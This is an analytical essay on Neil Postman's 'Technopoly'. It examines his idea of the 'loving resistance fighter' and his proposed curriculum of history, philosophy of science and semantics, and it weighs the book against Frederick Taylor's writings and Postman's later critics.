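# Neil Postman's "loving resistance fighter": the remedy proposed in Technopoly

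## The problem Postman wanted to answer

Neil Postman (1931–2003) was an American educator and cultural critic who taught at New York University for more than forty years. In *Technopoly* (1992), he argued that the United States had become the first "technopoly", a culture that takes its goals, authority and satisfactions from technology. In the final chapter, he proposes that individuals become "loving resistance fighters", who keep a critical distance from every technology while holding on to the best stories of their own culture, and that schools rebuild the curriculum around the history of human discovery. Both proposals respond to his diagnosis of American culture, so readers who doubt the diagnosis will have less use for them.

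Postman began as a teacher of English. According to The New York Times' *Neil Postman, 72, Mass Media Critic, Dies* (2003), he joined New York University in 1959, founded its program in media ecology in 1971, and for a decade edited *Et Cetera*, the journal of general semantics, a movement concerned with how words relate to things. The Media Ecology Association's *What Is Media Ecology?* gives a 1970 definition of the field as "the study of media as environments". In Postman's sense, an environment gives people roles and limits what they can see and say, mostly without their noticing. Strate (2004) quotes a later version, based on the Petri dish, that defines a medium as a technology within which a culture grows. *Technopoly* applies the idea to technological change, comparing it to removing the caterpillars from a habitat, which leaves a different habitat rather than the old one minus caterpillars.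 Asking whether a new device does its job well therefore misses most of its effects.

In Salon's *Neil Postman* (2003), a former student recalls that he wrote his twenty books with a felt-tip pen, owned no computer, and refused any device that promised to improve something he had no complaint about. Teachers College's *Educator, Author, and Social Critic Neil Postman Dies* quotes him telling an interviewer, "I am not a Luddite". *Technopoly* supports that claim better than his habits do. It opens with Plato's story of King Thamus, who rejects the invention of writing because it will weaken memory and give people a false reputation for wisdom. Postman agrees with the king about the harm but faults him for seeing nothing else, since every technology is both a burden and a blessing. His complaint is that Americans have lost any standpoint outside technology from which to weigh its gains against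 its losses.

### Three kinds of culture

To say when this happened, Postman sorts cultures into three types. The first is the tool-using culture, which on his account covers every society before the seventeenth century. A culture is of this type, however many tools it has, if its beliefs direct the invention of tools and limit their use. In the early twelfth century, for example, Pope Innocent II forbade the use of the crossbow against Christians, under threat of anathema. He permitted its use against Muslims, but for Postman the example holds because a religious authority had jurisdiction over a weapon.

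In a technocracy, tools become central to a culture's thinking, and tradition survives but has to struggle. Postman dates the first technocracy to England in the later eighteenth century, but his best example of technological and traditional thinking coexisting uneasily is an American, Mark Twain. Twain listed the spindles and looms of the Natchez cotton mills with open delight and lost a lot of money on new inventions, yet his novels affirm personal loyalty, regional tradition and the wisdom of the old.

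Under technopoly the older way of thinking disappears without being banned. People redefine religion, family, truth, privacy and intelligence to suit their machines, and the alternatives come to seem irrelevant. One example is HAGOTH, a $1,500 machine that Postman describes on page 92. It measured the stress in a telephone caller's voice and showed green lights for truthfulness and red ones for its absence, which turned a question about honesty into one about vocal oscillations. Postman says the idea behind HAGOTH survives in the lie detectors that police officers and employers take seriously, even though the machine's disappearance from the market might suggest that buyers could still tell the two questions apart.

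Postman admits that no such classification fits history neatly, and some of his own cases don't fit it. Saint Bernard tried to close the mills where prostitutes looked for customers, but failed because the twelfth-century economy depended on the mills. In 1370 Charles V ordered the citizens of Paris to run their working lives by the palace clock and made the churches follow it instead of the canonical hours. If commerce could override religion in a tool-using culture, the three types differ by degree. This helps Postman's argument more than it hurts it, because if technopoly made every alternative invisible, nobody could resist it or write a book against it. He needs the weaker claim that some alternatives remain visible, and he allows for it by calling the United States a young technopoly that is still developing.

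### What he found in Frederick Taylor

Postman concedes that any starting date for technopoly is arbitrary. He considers the Scopes trial of 1925, over the teaching of evolution, and passes over it as a quarrel about science and faith more than about faith in technology. He settles on the autumn of 1910, when the Interstate Commerce Commission held hearings on a request by the Northeastern railroads to raise freight rates. The railroads wanted to recover the cost of higher wages. Louis Brandeis, for the trade association opposing them, brought in engineers and managers who testified that the railroads could pay the wages and still cut costs by adopting "scientific management", the system of the engineer Frederick W. Taylor. The commission turned the railroads down, mostly because it thought they were making enough money already. But the hearings made Taylor a national figure, and his book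 appeared the following year. On page 51 Postman lists the assumptions he finds there:

1. Efficiency is the primary goal of human labor and thought, if not the only one.
2. Technical calculation is superior to human judgment in all respects.
3. Human judgment is in fact untrustworthy, because it is lax, ambiguous and needlessly complicated.
4. Subjectivity is an obstacle to clear thinking.
5. What nobody can measure either does not exist or has no value.
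6. Experts are the best people to guide and conduct the affairs of citizens.

The remedy in the last chapter reverses several of these beliefs, beginning with those about efficiency and calculation, so it matters how far Taylor held them.

Some of the list is plainly in Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). Taylor looks forward to "rules, laws, and formulae which replace the judgment of the individual workman", and says that the man came first in the past but the system must come first in future. His most famous illustration comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where a gang of about 75 men loaded pig iron onto railroad cars at an average of 12.5 long tons per man per day. Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. He picked out a laborer he calls Schmidt, raised his pay from $1.15 to $1.85 a day, and had a man with a watch tell him when to lift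 and when to sit down. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47.5 tons. Taylor draws the general lesson that the workman best suited to a job cannot understand the science of it without help from people above him.

Other items on the list owe more to Postman than to Taylor. Taylor names "maximum prosperity" for employer and employee as the principal object of management and treats efficiency as the means to it, whereas the first assumption makes efficiency the goal. The fifth is hard to find in Taylor's opening chapters, which deal with output and wages and offer no theory of what has value. Postman also writes that the system relieved workers of any responsibility to think, but he omits that managers in a planning room took over the thinking. Taylor describes the result as an almost equal division of work and responsibility between management and men. The division may not have been equal,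 but Taylor was proposing to move judgment from workers to managers, who would use calculation as a tool. Postman's argument needs a broader belief, that "technique of any kind can do our thinking for us", which he extrapolates from Taylor's system.

Postman is too generous to Taylor when he grants that Taylor devised the system only for industrial production and that others carried it further. Taylor had the ambition to run all of social life this way from the start. In his own introduction, he wrote that the same principles apply with equal force to the management of homes, farms, churches, universities and government departments.

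Postman does little to trace how Taylor's ideas got from 1911 to the America of 1992. He mentions attempts to apply Taylor's system in the army, the law, the home, the church and the schools, then says that Taylor's name faded while his ideas remained as the "scaffolding" of the culture. He also allows that one could as fairly begin with Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism. Taylor is most useful to him as someone who stated an attitude early and with unusual frankness, and the argument does not require that Taylor caused it.

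### The broken defenses

Postman gives four well-known reasons why Americans were ready to adopt this attitude: a habit of equating the new with the better, which Tocqueville had noticed; industrialists quick to exploit inventions; the evident success of those inventions; and a century of scholarship, from Darwin to Einstein, that had shaken older beliefs. He thinks a glut of information, a fifth and less familiar reason, was decisive.

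Printing produced an early version of the problem, and Europeans had more than two centuries to adapt to it. Among other things, they built schools. England had 34 in 1480 and 444 by 1660. The telegraph later led newspapers to sell reports from distant places whether or not readers could do anything with them. Photography, broadcasting and computers followed without a comparable period for people to adapt.

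To show the effect, Postman describes a prank he played on colleagues who had not yet seen the morning paper. He would tell them about a fascinating study, which he had invented, in which people lost weight by eating chocolate eclairs three times a day. About two-thirds of them believed him, or at least did not wholly disbelieve him. Postman presents the prank as comedy, and it is poor evidence, since ordinary politeness would produce many of the same replies. His explanation, which compares facts to playing cards, is better. Someone turning over a new deck expects the ten of spades after the nine, but with a shuffled deck he expects no particular card, so no card can surprise him. Postman argues that, in the same way, no fact can surprise people who have no ordered picture of the world, and they will believe nearly anything that begins "A study has shown".

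Chapter five, "The Broken Defenses", is about the institutions that used to keep information in order. Postman compares them to an immune system. They worked largely by excluding information, and each had some theory of what to exclude and why. Courts are his clearest case: judges exclude most hearsay, and juries do not learn of a defendant's earlier convictions, because a theory of justice determines what is relevant. Universities do something similar with their course catalogues, which is why his own offered no course in astrology. Families kept certain subjects from children, political parties taught their members whose word to trust, and religions guided believers on what to read and what to avoid.

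On page 72, Postman describes how such defenses fail. Technology increases the supply of information and strains the existing controls, so people add new ones. When the new controls are themselves technical, they generate still more information, until nobody can manage the supply. People then have trouble finding meaning in their experience or imagining a reasonable future.

The technical substitutes he means are bureaucracy, expertise and what he calls technical machinery, such as intelligence tests, standardized forms and opinion polls. A bureaucracy excludes information just as a court does, but its only test of relevance is efficiency. Often this does no harm. When officials divided the world into 24 time zones in 1884, they ignored local solar time, and most people were glad of it. Postman objects to using the same method on moral and political questions. His extreme case is Adolf Eichmann,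 who answered the charge of crimes against humanity by saying that he had handled only the technical problem of moving people from place to place. Similarly, he thinks experts do well with rockets and sewers, less well with medicine, and disastrously with family life and education. He denies that there can be any experts in child-rearing or friendship. Once an institution acts on an intelligence test score, it treats the score as the person's intelligence for all its purposes.

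The evidence that the old defenses have collapsed is uneven. Postman says the rules of relevance in court have stayed fairly stable, so at least one defense was still working when he wrote. He calls it obvious to everyone that the family can no longer control what its children learn, and gives no further support for the claim.

A deeper difficulty is that an institution can filter information very effectively and still be wrong. Postman grew up in a Democratic household that treated whatever Republicans said as rubbish. He doesn't argue that this theory was correct, but he values the clarity it gave. By that standard, Cardinal Bellarmine was also maintaining a working filter when he opposed Galileo, as Postman more or less says. Postman rejects every kind of fundamentalism on page 80, but his account of filters gives no way to decide which ones deserve rebuilding. That decision requires some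 idea of what the information is for.

### Why caution is not enough

Postman takes up that question in chapter ten, and his answer is bleak. He argues that cultures need narratives, meaning stories of human history that make sense of the past and present and give guidance for the future. Jefferson could say that the purpose of education was to teach the young to protect their liberties. But when people ask why a classroom should have computers, the accepted answer is that they make learning more efficient and more interesting, which is an answer about means. Postman generalizes the point on page 179, where he writes that the technopoly story "is without a moral center" and has efficiency, interest and economic advance in place of one.

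If he is right, a remedy of caution alone would fail. Someone who distrusts every poll and every test still needs a reason to prefer one use of technology to another, and Postman thinks the surrounding culture no longer supplies one. A purpose without caution would be no safer. Postman observes that Hitler's story of Aryan supremacy gave Germans meaning, pride and explicit ideals, and that the Reich it promised would last a thousand years lasted twelve. He does not expect teachers to find a better story by themselves, since such stories must come partly from politics. He was writing in the fourth week of the 1991 war against Iraq, which the President had justified by appealing to the American "life-style" and the Secretary of State by appealing to jobs.

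The last chapter begins defensively. Postman remarks that everyone asks cultural critics for the solution, but that critics are rarely any good at practical suggestions, which is why they became critics. An appraisal in The New Atlantis after his death also noted that he offered no easy solutions. He calls his proposal "a reasonable response (hardly a solution)", and on page 182 he divides it into two parts, one for the individual to carry out "irrespective of what the culture is doing" and one for the culture to carry out whatever any single person does. The division matches his description of technopoly, at the start of chapter five, as both a state of culture and a state of mind. For the individual, he proposes the principle of the loving resistance fighter, but he gives no "how to" list because he has spent a good part of the book ridiculing experts on living. For the culture, he proposes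 a curriculum. He describes himself as "armed less with solutions than with problems", and one problem is that if people lost their bearings because their institutions failed, it is not obvious how a person acting alone, "irrespective" of the culture, is supposed to get them back.

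## What the individual is asked to do

Postman argues that individuals can still remember the country's older stories, even if American institutions have stopped passing them on, and can use those stories to judge technology. He presents his advice as a "Talmudic-like principle", a one-line doctrine followed by a commentary, in the manner of Rabbi Hillel. The doctrine is "You must try to be a loving resistance fighter." The commentary, on pages 182 to 185, explains the two halves of the phrase in turn.

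### What there is to love

By "loving", Postman means staying attached, despite the confusion and stupidity one sees, to the stories and emblems that gave the United States its old standing as "the hope of the world". His best evidence that they still inspire people comes from abroad. The Chinese students in Tiananmen Square built a papier-mâché Statue of Liberty rather than a figure of Karl Marx or a model of the Eiffel Tower, and students in Prague read Thomas Jefferson aloud in the streets in 1989. Postman also gives American reasons for affection, including the invention of public education for all citizens, the immigrants who still arrive, and the protests against the Vietnam War, which he thinks may be the only case in history of public opinion forcing a government to change its foreign policy. That last claim is doubtful, but he is listing things that may help a reader "warm to" the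 country, not offering a balanced assessment.

Love matters to Postman's argument because people need a basis for resistance. In the spring of 1990, he attended a retreat outside Washington where 23 Democratic congressmen spent two days discussing the country's future. Eight of their ten consultants were pollsters, who reported, among other trends, that people had lost interest in the women's movement and did not consider environmental issues paramount. By Postman's account, the congressmen let these results override their own experience, and none asked how the pollsters had worded the questions.

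Besides objecting to badly worded poll questions, Postman holds, and attributes to Jefferson, the view that an opinion is a process of thinking in which people acquire knowledge and argue with one another. A pollster who extracts a yes or a no therefore hasn't measured an opinion. Without some attachment to that older idea of self-government, it would be hard to say what was wrong with the congressmen's retreat, since they were trying to do what voters wanted.

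### The ten traits

Postman lists ten traits of the resistance fighter, in no particular order. The table groups them by subject and pairs each with the assumption it reverses. Postman drew these assumptions from Frederick Taylor's scientific management.

| Subject | The resistance fighter | Taylor's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and experts | Ignores a poll without knowing what the pollster asked, and why | Experts are the best guides to public affairs |
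| | Does not believe that numbers are magic, or mistake calculation for judgment and precision for truth | Calculation is superior to judgment, which nobody should trust |
| | Does not let psychology or any "social science" displace the language and thought of common sense | Subjectivity is an obstacle to clear thinking |
| Efficiency | Refuses to make efficiency the highest goal of human relations | Efficiency is the primary goal of labor and thought |
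| Progress | Is at least suspicious of the idea of progress, and does not confuse information with understanding | None directly |
| | Admires technical ingenuity without thinking it the highest human achievement | None directly |
| Family and age | Does not regard old people as irrelevant | None directly |
| | Takes family loyalty and honor seriously, and expects to "touch someone" only in the same room | What nobody can measure has no value |
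| Religion and tradition | Takes the great religious narratives seriously, and does not think that only science produces truth | What nobody can measure does not exist |
| | Knows the sacred from the profane, and does not make light of tradition in order to be modern | What nobody can measure has no value |

The traits that concern numbers, experts and efficiency correspond closely to Taylor's system, and those later in the list correspond less closely. Taylor's system has little to do with old people or with progress in general. The traits that concern those subjects respond to a different part of Postman's diagnosis, the American love of novelty, which he thinks industrialists fed by persuading people that the future owed nothing to the past.

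Several of the traits are less demanding than they seem. The resistance fighter may read polls after finding out what the questions were. Postman doesn't want people to give up statistics, either. On page 138 he says that if one in four young black men has spent time in prison, and the nation spends 23 percent less on educating black children than white children, those figures may reveal a cause and suggest a course of action. He objects to numbers that nobody can use, and to numbers that people accept in place of a decision.

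The resistance fighter's trust in common sense over psychology is a weaker trait. By Postman's own account, people have no ordered picture of the world to check a claim against, so their common sense is a poor defense against psychologists until the history and stories he recommends have repaired it.

Postman's resistance fighter refuses to treat efficiency as the "pre-eminent" goal of "human relations". Without either qualifier, he would seem to oppose efficiency in general. He has no reason to resist a railroad that moves freight with less coal. He resists when someone treats a friendship, a classroom or a vote as a process whose main virtue is a low cost per unit. Even then he does not call efficiency worthless. He asks who considers it a gain and what may have been lost to achieve it, questions that Postman says on page 11 the promoters of computers discreetly neglect to mention.

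### Critical distance

Postman ties these traits together by arguing that every technology comes out of some economic and political context and brings "a program, an agenda, and a philosophy" along, which may or may not be good for human life. Every technology therefore requires "scrutiny, criticism, and control". A resistance fighter keeps an "epistemological and psychic distance" from any technology, so that it always seems somewhat strange and never inevitable or natural.

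Postman's history of the numerical grade shows how the steps work. The context is that Sylvanus Thayer, superintendent of the military academy at West Point, borrowed the practice from the École Polytechnique in Paris and introduced it in 1817 as part of a system of written reports and ranks. The agenda, according to Postman, is competition among students and the illusion that someone can calculate a person's worth. Two of Thayer's cadets later carried his methods into industry, one to the Springfield Armory and the other to the Western Railroad. A teacher who knows this history can keep grading, because the origin of a practice doesn't settle whether it is useful today. But the teacher can no longer regard a mark of 83 as a property of the student's essay, and can ask when a written comment would work better.

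Postman doesn't explain what he means by "epistemological" and "psychic" distance. The natural reading is that the first means knowing that people made a technology and why, while the second means not feeling that life would be unthinkable without it. A person can have the first without the second, for example by knowing the history of the telephone but still feeling compelled to answer whenever it rings.

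In a later talk, *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change* (1998), Postman explains more clearly why he wants technology to look strange. He borrows the word "myth" from the French critic Roland Barthes for the tendency to treat human inventions as part of nature. He used to ask his students when the alphabet was invented, and the question astonished them, as though he had asked when clouds were invented. He then imagines proposing that television should broadcast only from 5 to 11 in the evening, or without commercials. The average American, he says, would find this as ridiculous as a proposal that the sun should rise at 10. People cannot modify what they take for a fact of nature, so they need some distance from a technology before they can control it.

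### The College Board's missing essay

Postman gives his most compact example in a note to chapter eight. On November 1, 1990, the College Board decided not to add an essay to the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which American colleges use to choose students. The Board would keep judging writing by multiple-choice questions, which in Postman's view measure how well someone has memorized the rules of grammar, spelling and punctuation. He thinks the best way to find out how well people write is to ask them to write something.

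Postman treats this as an example of the "tyranny of statistics" and doesn't give the Board's reasons for using multiple choice. A machine can score the answers quickly and cheaply, and it will always give the same answers the same score, whereas two readers of an essay may disagree. Multiple choice is therefore fairer as well as faster, and Postman should have said so. But the questions don't measure whether a student can find something to say, put it in order and make a reader follow it, which is most of what people mean by writing well.

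The omission matters because people forget it and schools prepare students for the tests that colleges use. In the 1998 talk, Postman says that the men in Princeton, New Jersey, who developed standardized tests had more influence on American education than John Dewey. He argues that the tests redefined learning and that schools reorganized the curriculum around them.

The Board later changed course, adding a required essay in 2005, making it optional in 2016 and dropping it for most students in 2021. Readers scored the essay on a numerical scale, so the change addressed Postman's complaint about multiple choice but not his complaint about numbers. The example also shows a limit of his remedy, because a seventeen-year-old who sees the test as strange, knows who made it and doubts that it measures writing still has to take it if the college requires a score. Distance helps that student avoid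 treating a low score as a verdict on his or her mind, but only colleges and the Board can change the test.

### Questions for any technology

Chapter eleven tells the resistance fighter to scrutinize technologies but not how. Postman supplied a method later in the decade. ASCD's *Centuries of Learning* (1997), a report in an educators' magazine on a talk he gave that September, lists six questions:

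1. What is the problem to which this technology is the solution?
2. Whose problem is it, who will benefit from solving it, and who will pay?
3. What new problems will follow if the technology solves the old one?
4. Which people and institutions might the solution harm most seriously?
5. What changes in language does the technology encourage?
6. What sort of people and institutions will gain political power from it?

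In his 1998 talk, Postman adds two questions for a technology's promoters: whose interests do they represent, and from whom will they be withholding power? He also says that asking what a technology will undo is more important than asking what it will do, because people so rarely ask the first question.

Applying the list to the multiple-choice writing test shows how much the list adds to chapter eleven. The test solves a real problem, since colleges have to compare applicants from schools whose grades mean different things. But the problem belongs to the colleges, while students pay the fees and spend hours preparing. The test creates a new problem when schools bend their curriculum toward it. It harms students who write forcefully but spell badly, and teachers who would rather assign essays. "Writing ability" comes to mean spotting errors, and an unelected organization gains a say in what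 schools teach. None of this proves that the test does more harm than good, but it gives a school board something to discuss, which the advice to find technology "somewhat strange" does not.

In *Building a Bridge to the Eighteenth Century* (1999), Postman calls the first question the most obvious one and says that some technologies solve problems "that no normal person would regard as significant". He never used the cruise control in his own car because he didn't find it a problem to keep his foot on the gas pedal. A driver with a bad knee would answer differently, so the first question is not much use without the second. A reader who published notes on the book in 2022 objected that entertainment, such as TikTok, needs no problem to solve. Boredom could count as a problem, but then nearly every technology would pass the first question, and people would have to use the questions about harm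 and power to decide which to accept.

### Objections and replies

The first reviewers paid the remedy little attention. Kirkus Reviews (1991) admired the book and mentioned only "some modest suggestions" at the end. Publishers Weekly (1993) found both "provocative insights and cliched criticisms" in the book, but didn't say which it found in the last chapter. The Christian Science Monitor's *Needed*, a friendly review from April 1992, quoted the passage on distance and took Postman to mean that the country could get back on the right road if enough resistance fighters pointed out that it was on the wrong one. Nothing in the chapter is that hopeful, and Postman never says how many resistance fighters would be enough.

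Postman's opening chapter raises one difficulty. He writes on page 7 that a technology's uses follow largely from its structure, and that once a culture has admitted it, "it plays out its hand". He allows that a culture may refuse a technology, but by 1992 Americans had long since admitted the automobile and the television set, two of the technologies he says on page 185 require control. If they were bound to play out their hands, it was too late to control them.

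Postman seems to have believed something weaker than his claim on page 7 that a technology "plays out its hand". In a C-SPAN interview in August 1992, he imagined a national vote on the automobile in 1906, with all its benefits and harms known in advance. He thought most Americans would go ahead anyway, but that someone would ask how to avoid some of the harms, and that people could probably have done so even with the knowledge of the time. He also conceded that television had surprised him. When he wrote *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, his 1985 attack on the medium, he would have thought any channel of talking heads was doomed, yet C-SPAN and some other quiet channels had found viewers, which a strict reading of page 7 would rule out. He can defend the claim that a design favors some uses over others, which leaves people room to regulate a technology but not to make it serve any purpose they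 like. "Plays out its hand" overstates the influence of design, while his remark in the 1998 talk that technology's capacity for good or evil "rests entirely on human awareness" overstates people's control.

Even if control is possible, individuals may not be able to exercise it. In *The postman always rings twice*, Rob Horning disputes little of Postman's account of technological change, but places him among critics who present resistance as "both necessary and futile". In the view Horning attributes to them, the critic sees the danger, everyone else is too comfortable to listen, and people can only struggle privately against their own worst instincts. Horning relies mostly on *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, but a passage in *Technopoly* would have supported his point better. On page 10, Postman supposes that clearheaded blacksmiths knew the automobile would make them obsolete, asks what they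 could have done about it, and answers, "Weep, if nothing else."

McCullough's doctoral dissertation at Duquesne University, *Neil Postman's Loving Resistance Fighter* (2023), defends Postman against the charges of pessimism, determinism and Luddism. McCullough argues that the loving resistance fighter offers practices that keep a person from despairing or giving in to technopoly, and that distance makes for clearer judgment. This answers the charge of futility well, but only for the resister's own life. A blacksmith who understands what is happening to him may be better off than one who sings the praises of the car, but both lose the forge, and his understanding does nothing for the trade. McCullough also sees the figure as grounds for refusing "both technology and modernity", which goes further than Postman does. Postman's resistance fighter admires ingenuity, and Postman told C-SPAN that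 machinery had given people longer and cleaner lives.

Postman does say on page 185 that political action and social policy are useful. He mentions the environmental movement, possible legal restrictions on computer technology, and the reaction against widespread testing. But he gives the subject only one paragraph before turning to schools, and none of the ten traits requires anyone to vote, organize or join anything. Horning is right about that much. Postman's resistance fighter has a set of attitudes, without the comrades or chain of command that a wartime resistance fighter has.

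Horning also complains that Postman stops short of criticizing capitalism, which Horning considers the larger problem. Postman saw the problem of ownership but drew a mild conclusion from it. He says on page 12 that entrepreneurs exploit American optimism because they know it is unwise to reveal the drawbacks of technological change. In the 1998 talk he calls capitalists "cultural risk takers" who "need to be carefully watched and disciplined", while denying that he is arguing for socialism. He told C-SPAN that viewers who don't know who pays for a news program, and who profits from it, are "quite disarmed". In these remarks, he doesn't give anyone the job of watching and disciplining capitalists.

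The omission has a theoretical source. Forsberg (2021), in *Media and Culture*, traces much of Postman's thinking to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who believed that technique dominates society, as Marx had believed the economy did. Someone who accepts Ellul's view will look first at how a machine affects people's minds and only later at who owns it.

Stephens (2014), in *Toward a More Substantive Media Ecology*, makes a different criticism, about the material effects of media rather than their ownership. Postman often said that people live in two worlds, one of things and events and one of words about them. Stephens argues that Postman treated the second as separate and more urgent, so his "ecology" of media was a metaphor that left out the physical damage done by making, running and discarding the equipment. The criticism applies to the ten traits, since someone could have all of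 them without ever considering what happens to a discarded television. The questions Postman added later do better, since his own examples of new problems included pollution from cars.

The last objection is that Postman seems to contradict himself about love of country. He asks the individual to cherish the American story, but four pages later, on page 186, he rejects love of country as a unifying theme for schools because experience shows that it "invariably translates into love of government". His examples suggest that the two positions are consistent. The students in Tiananmen Square raised their statue against a government, and he counts dissent over Vietnam among the things to be proud of. A person can love those episodes without loving any administration, but a public school that tries to teach the same love is itself part of the government.

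Readers outside the United States must substitute stories of their own. Americans also have a problem, because Postman's instruction to keep the nation's stories close does not specify which ones. He praises the country as "a series of experiments that the world watches with wonder", and then names technopoly as the third great experiment, after political and religious freedom and mass immigration. Edison and Ford belong to the story as much as Jefferson does, and an American who loves it for its boldness has a reason to cheer them on, although Postman wants that love to go to Jefferson.

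## What schools are asked to teach

Postman leaves readers to decide for themselves how to live as resistance fighters, and spends the rest of his last chapter on schools, which he thinks can help young people find their own ways of doing so. He calls school an unusual technology because people constantly scrutinize, criticize and modify it. He adds that Americans rely on schools to correct mistakes that defeat their other institutions, and quotes the historian Lawrence Cremin's remark that whenever Americans need a revolution, they get a new curriculum. The remark is better read as a warning than as a recommendation. Postman seems to know this, since he adds that his own earlier proposals met with "something less than widespread acclamation".

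### Choosing a theme

Postman considers the ordinary curriculum a hodgepodge. Students move between subjects that no idea connects, and leave with marketable skills but no point of view. In chapter ten, *The Great Symbol Drain*, he discusses two authors who had tried to do better. E. D. Hirsch Jr., in *Cultural Literacy* (1987), listed the names, dates and sayings that educated Americans recognize. Postman mocks some of the omissions (the first edition had Babe Ruth but not Hank Aaron, who hit more home runs), but his serious complaint is that Hirsch described an educated person without saying what an education is for. Knowing these references is part of an education but not its purpose, just as basketball players have to learn lay-up shots but don't take up the game to make them. Allan Bloom, in *The Closing of the American Mind*, did offer a purpose, which was to give students a moral and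 intellectual foundation through reading Plato, Aristotle and Saint Augustine.

Postman respects Bloom more than Hirsch but rejects a Great Books program because he thinks there is now too much knowledge for so limited a list to organize. He rejects religion as a unifying theme because few people still believe that learning is for the glory of God. He rejects love of country because he thinks it turns into love of government. He also rejects "emotional health", which he associates with the psychologists Carl Rogers and Abraham Maslow, because it would leave students nothing to study except their own feelings, in a culture that already makes too much of the self. Postman had been friendlier to Rogers in a 1969 speech to English teachers, in which he cited with approval Rogers's opinion that teaching is a vastly overrated activity.

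Postman chooses the ascent of humanity as his theme, "with all due apprehension". He adapts it from the mathematician Jacob Bronowski's book *The Ascent of Man*, which accompanied a 1973 television series. The theme covers people's attempts to conquer "loneliness, ignorance, and disorder" through science, art and religion. Schools could keep most of their present subjects and tell this story from the earliest grades through college. Each subject would become a kind of battleground, where every idea marks a spot where "someone fell and someone rose". An educated person would know how knowledge began and grew, and be able to follow the argument.

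The growth of knowledge is as much a problem for Postman's theme, the ascent of humanity, as for the Great Books, and he doesn't explain why it rules out only the latter. The theme is also hard to reconcile with his resistance fighter, who is supposed to be suspicious of progress. Postman calls the ascent a story "dominated by astonishing and repeated victories", yet he accuses technopoly of promising "progress without limits". He could reply that he is celebrating understanding and art, and that students who know how often confident people have been wrong will be harder to impress. Still, a teacher could tell the same story as a long climb toward the computer, and Postman says little to discourage that.

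### Every subject as history

Postman's largest proposed change is that every teacher should be a history teacher. Students would study Democritus along with the atom, Faraday along with electricity, and Haydn along with music. Postman argues that teaching only what biologists know today, without what they once thought they knew, turns knowledge into "a mere consumer product". A chemistry class might begin with phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. Before learning about oxygen, students would learn why able people believed in phlogiston and why the theory had difficulty explaining the discovery that metals gain weight when heated in air.

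Postman's own example of a link between religion and science is weak. He says the Big Bang theory "confirms in essential details" the biblical account of creation, and he wants children to see the connection between speculation in an ancient Hebrew tent and speculation at MIT. But Genesis puts the earth before the sun and stars. A student with any historical training ought to point out that the two accounts share the idea of a beginning and not much else.

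If other teachers cover the history of their own subjects, the history teacher can become what Postman calls a "histories teacher". This teacher shows students that every history is a theory about why things changed, written from a point of view and often meant to glorify or condemn the present. A class might read an American and a British schoolbook on the Revolution, list what each leaves out, and ask what the writers must have believed to leave it out. Students would still need to learn at least one history properly to judge the others. Postman is impatient with quarrels over whether schools should cover the Holocaust or the Trail of Tears. He thinks they should, but wants to know whether students will learn to explain such events by the acts of a maniac, economic greed, human nature, or something else.

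Postman expects the objection that comparative history is too abstract for children. He answers that its abstractness is a reason to teach it, because the surrounding culture already gives them plenty of events and hardly any concepts. This explains why he wants ten-year-olds to study it, but doesn't show that they can. He also says that the teacher should provide "some sense of how histories may be evaluated", but he supplies none. A teacher covering the Holocaust would badly need it, since some accounts are false.

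### Philosophy of science

Postman also wants every school, from elementary through college, to require a course in the philosophy of science. He guesses that not one student in fifty knows what "induction" means, and that 90 percent of schools teach chemistry as if they were training druggists. The course would cover scientific language, proof, the sources of hypotheses, the role of imagination and the conditions of a valid experiment. It would give special attention to error and disproof because, he says, scientific statements differ from others in being falsifiable (p. 193).

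The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. If a theory predicts an event and the event happens, the theory may still be wrong, because a different theory could have predicted the same thing. If the event doesn't happen, either the theory or another assumption behind the prediction is wrong. Popper concluded that a scientific statement must rule out some possible observation. Anyone with a copper rod can test the statement "Copper expands when heated", but no misfortune would count against "Everything happens for the best in the long run". Even young students could sort sentences from a newspaper in this way.

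Postman presents falsifiability as the settled test of what counts as science, but philosophers dispute it. Larry Laudan argued in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983) that the test is too broad. The claim that the earth is flat would count as scientific, since it can be falsified and has been. Falsification is also less decisive in practice than it sounds. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and looked for an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another planet and found none, and Einstein later explained the discrepancy with a new theory. These problems don't ruin the course, because "What would change your mind?" is a good question even if it doesn't mark the border of science. A class could also study the dispute between Popper and his critics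 as another of Postman's battlegrounds.

The best-known study of whether history of science changes how students think about science had discouraging results. Abd-El-Khalick and Lederman (2000), in *The Influence of History of Science Courses on Students' Views of Nature of Science*, gave open-ended questionnaires to 166 college and graduate students and 15 trainee science teachers before and after they took such courses, and interviewed some of them. Nearly all began with inadequate views about several aspects of how science works, and very few changed them much. The courses had more effect where instructors discussed those aspects explicitly. The participants were adults, so the result may not carry over to children. It is some evidence against Postman's hope that historical teaching will by itself show students how knowledge develops, and some evidence for his separate course, where a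 teacher would address the matter directly.

### Semantics

Postman would add a course in semantics, also from elementary school through college. His version comes from general semantics, which Alfred Korzybski set out in *Science and Sanity* (1933) and S. I. Hayakawa made popular. Its best-known maxim is that the map is not the territory. Levinson, in *What General Semantics has influenced*, quotes Postman's colleague Terence Moran, who recalls that he and Postman built their graduate programs on Korzybski's principles and that Postman liked to call media ecology "general semantics writ large".

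Postman names five errors that young students can learn to avoid, but gives no examples of them. These would do:

- **Either-or thinking:** a boy decides that a classmate who isn't his friend must be his enemy.
- **Confused levels of abstraction:** a teacher who has had trouble with two brothers treats the third as trouble before he has done anything, as though a remark about the family described each child in it.
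- **Words taken for things:** a girl hears someone call her stupid and concludes that she is.
- **Sloganeering:** an official turns down a reasonable request with "If we do it for one, we have to do it for all", and never looks at the request.
- **Self-reflexiveness:** someone announces that all generalizations are false, without noticing that this is a generalization.

Teachers had been trying such lessons for decades. For *A study of Jane Lea Maynard's workbook*, Morris (1960) spent eight weeks teaching 22 eleventh graders the difference between "report language", which a reader can verify, and language that affects the feelings. Morris also describes a suggested lesson for much younger children, in which the teacher reads "The Little Red Hen" and asks them whether the hen could really talk and how they know. Catherine Minteer's *Words and What They Do to You* grew out of lessons for 300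 seventh and eighth graders at one Chicago school, in classes of more than forty.

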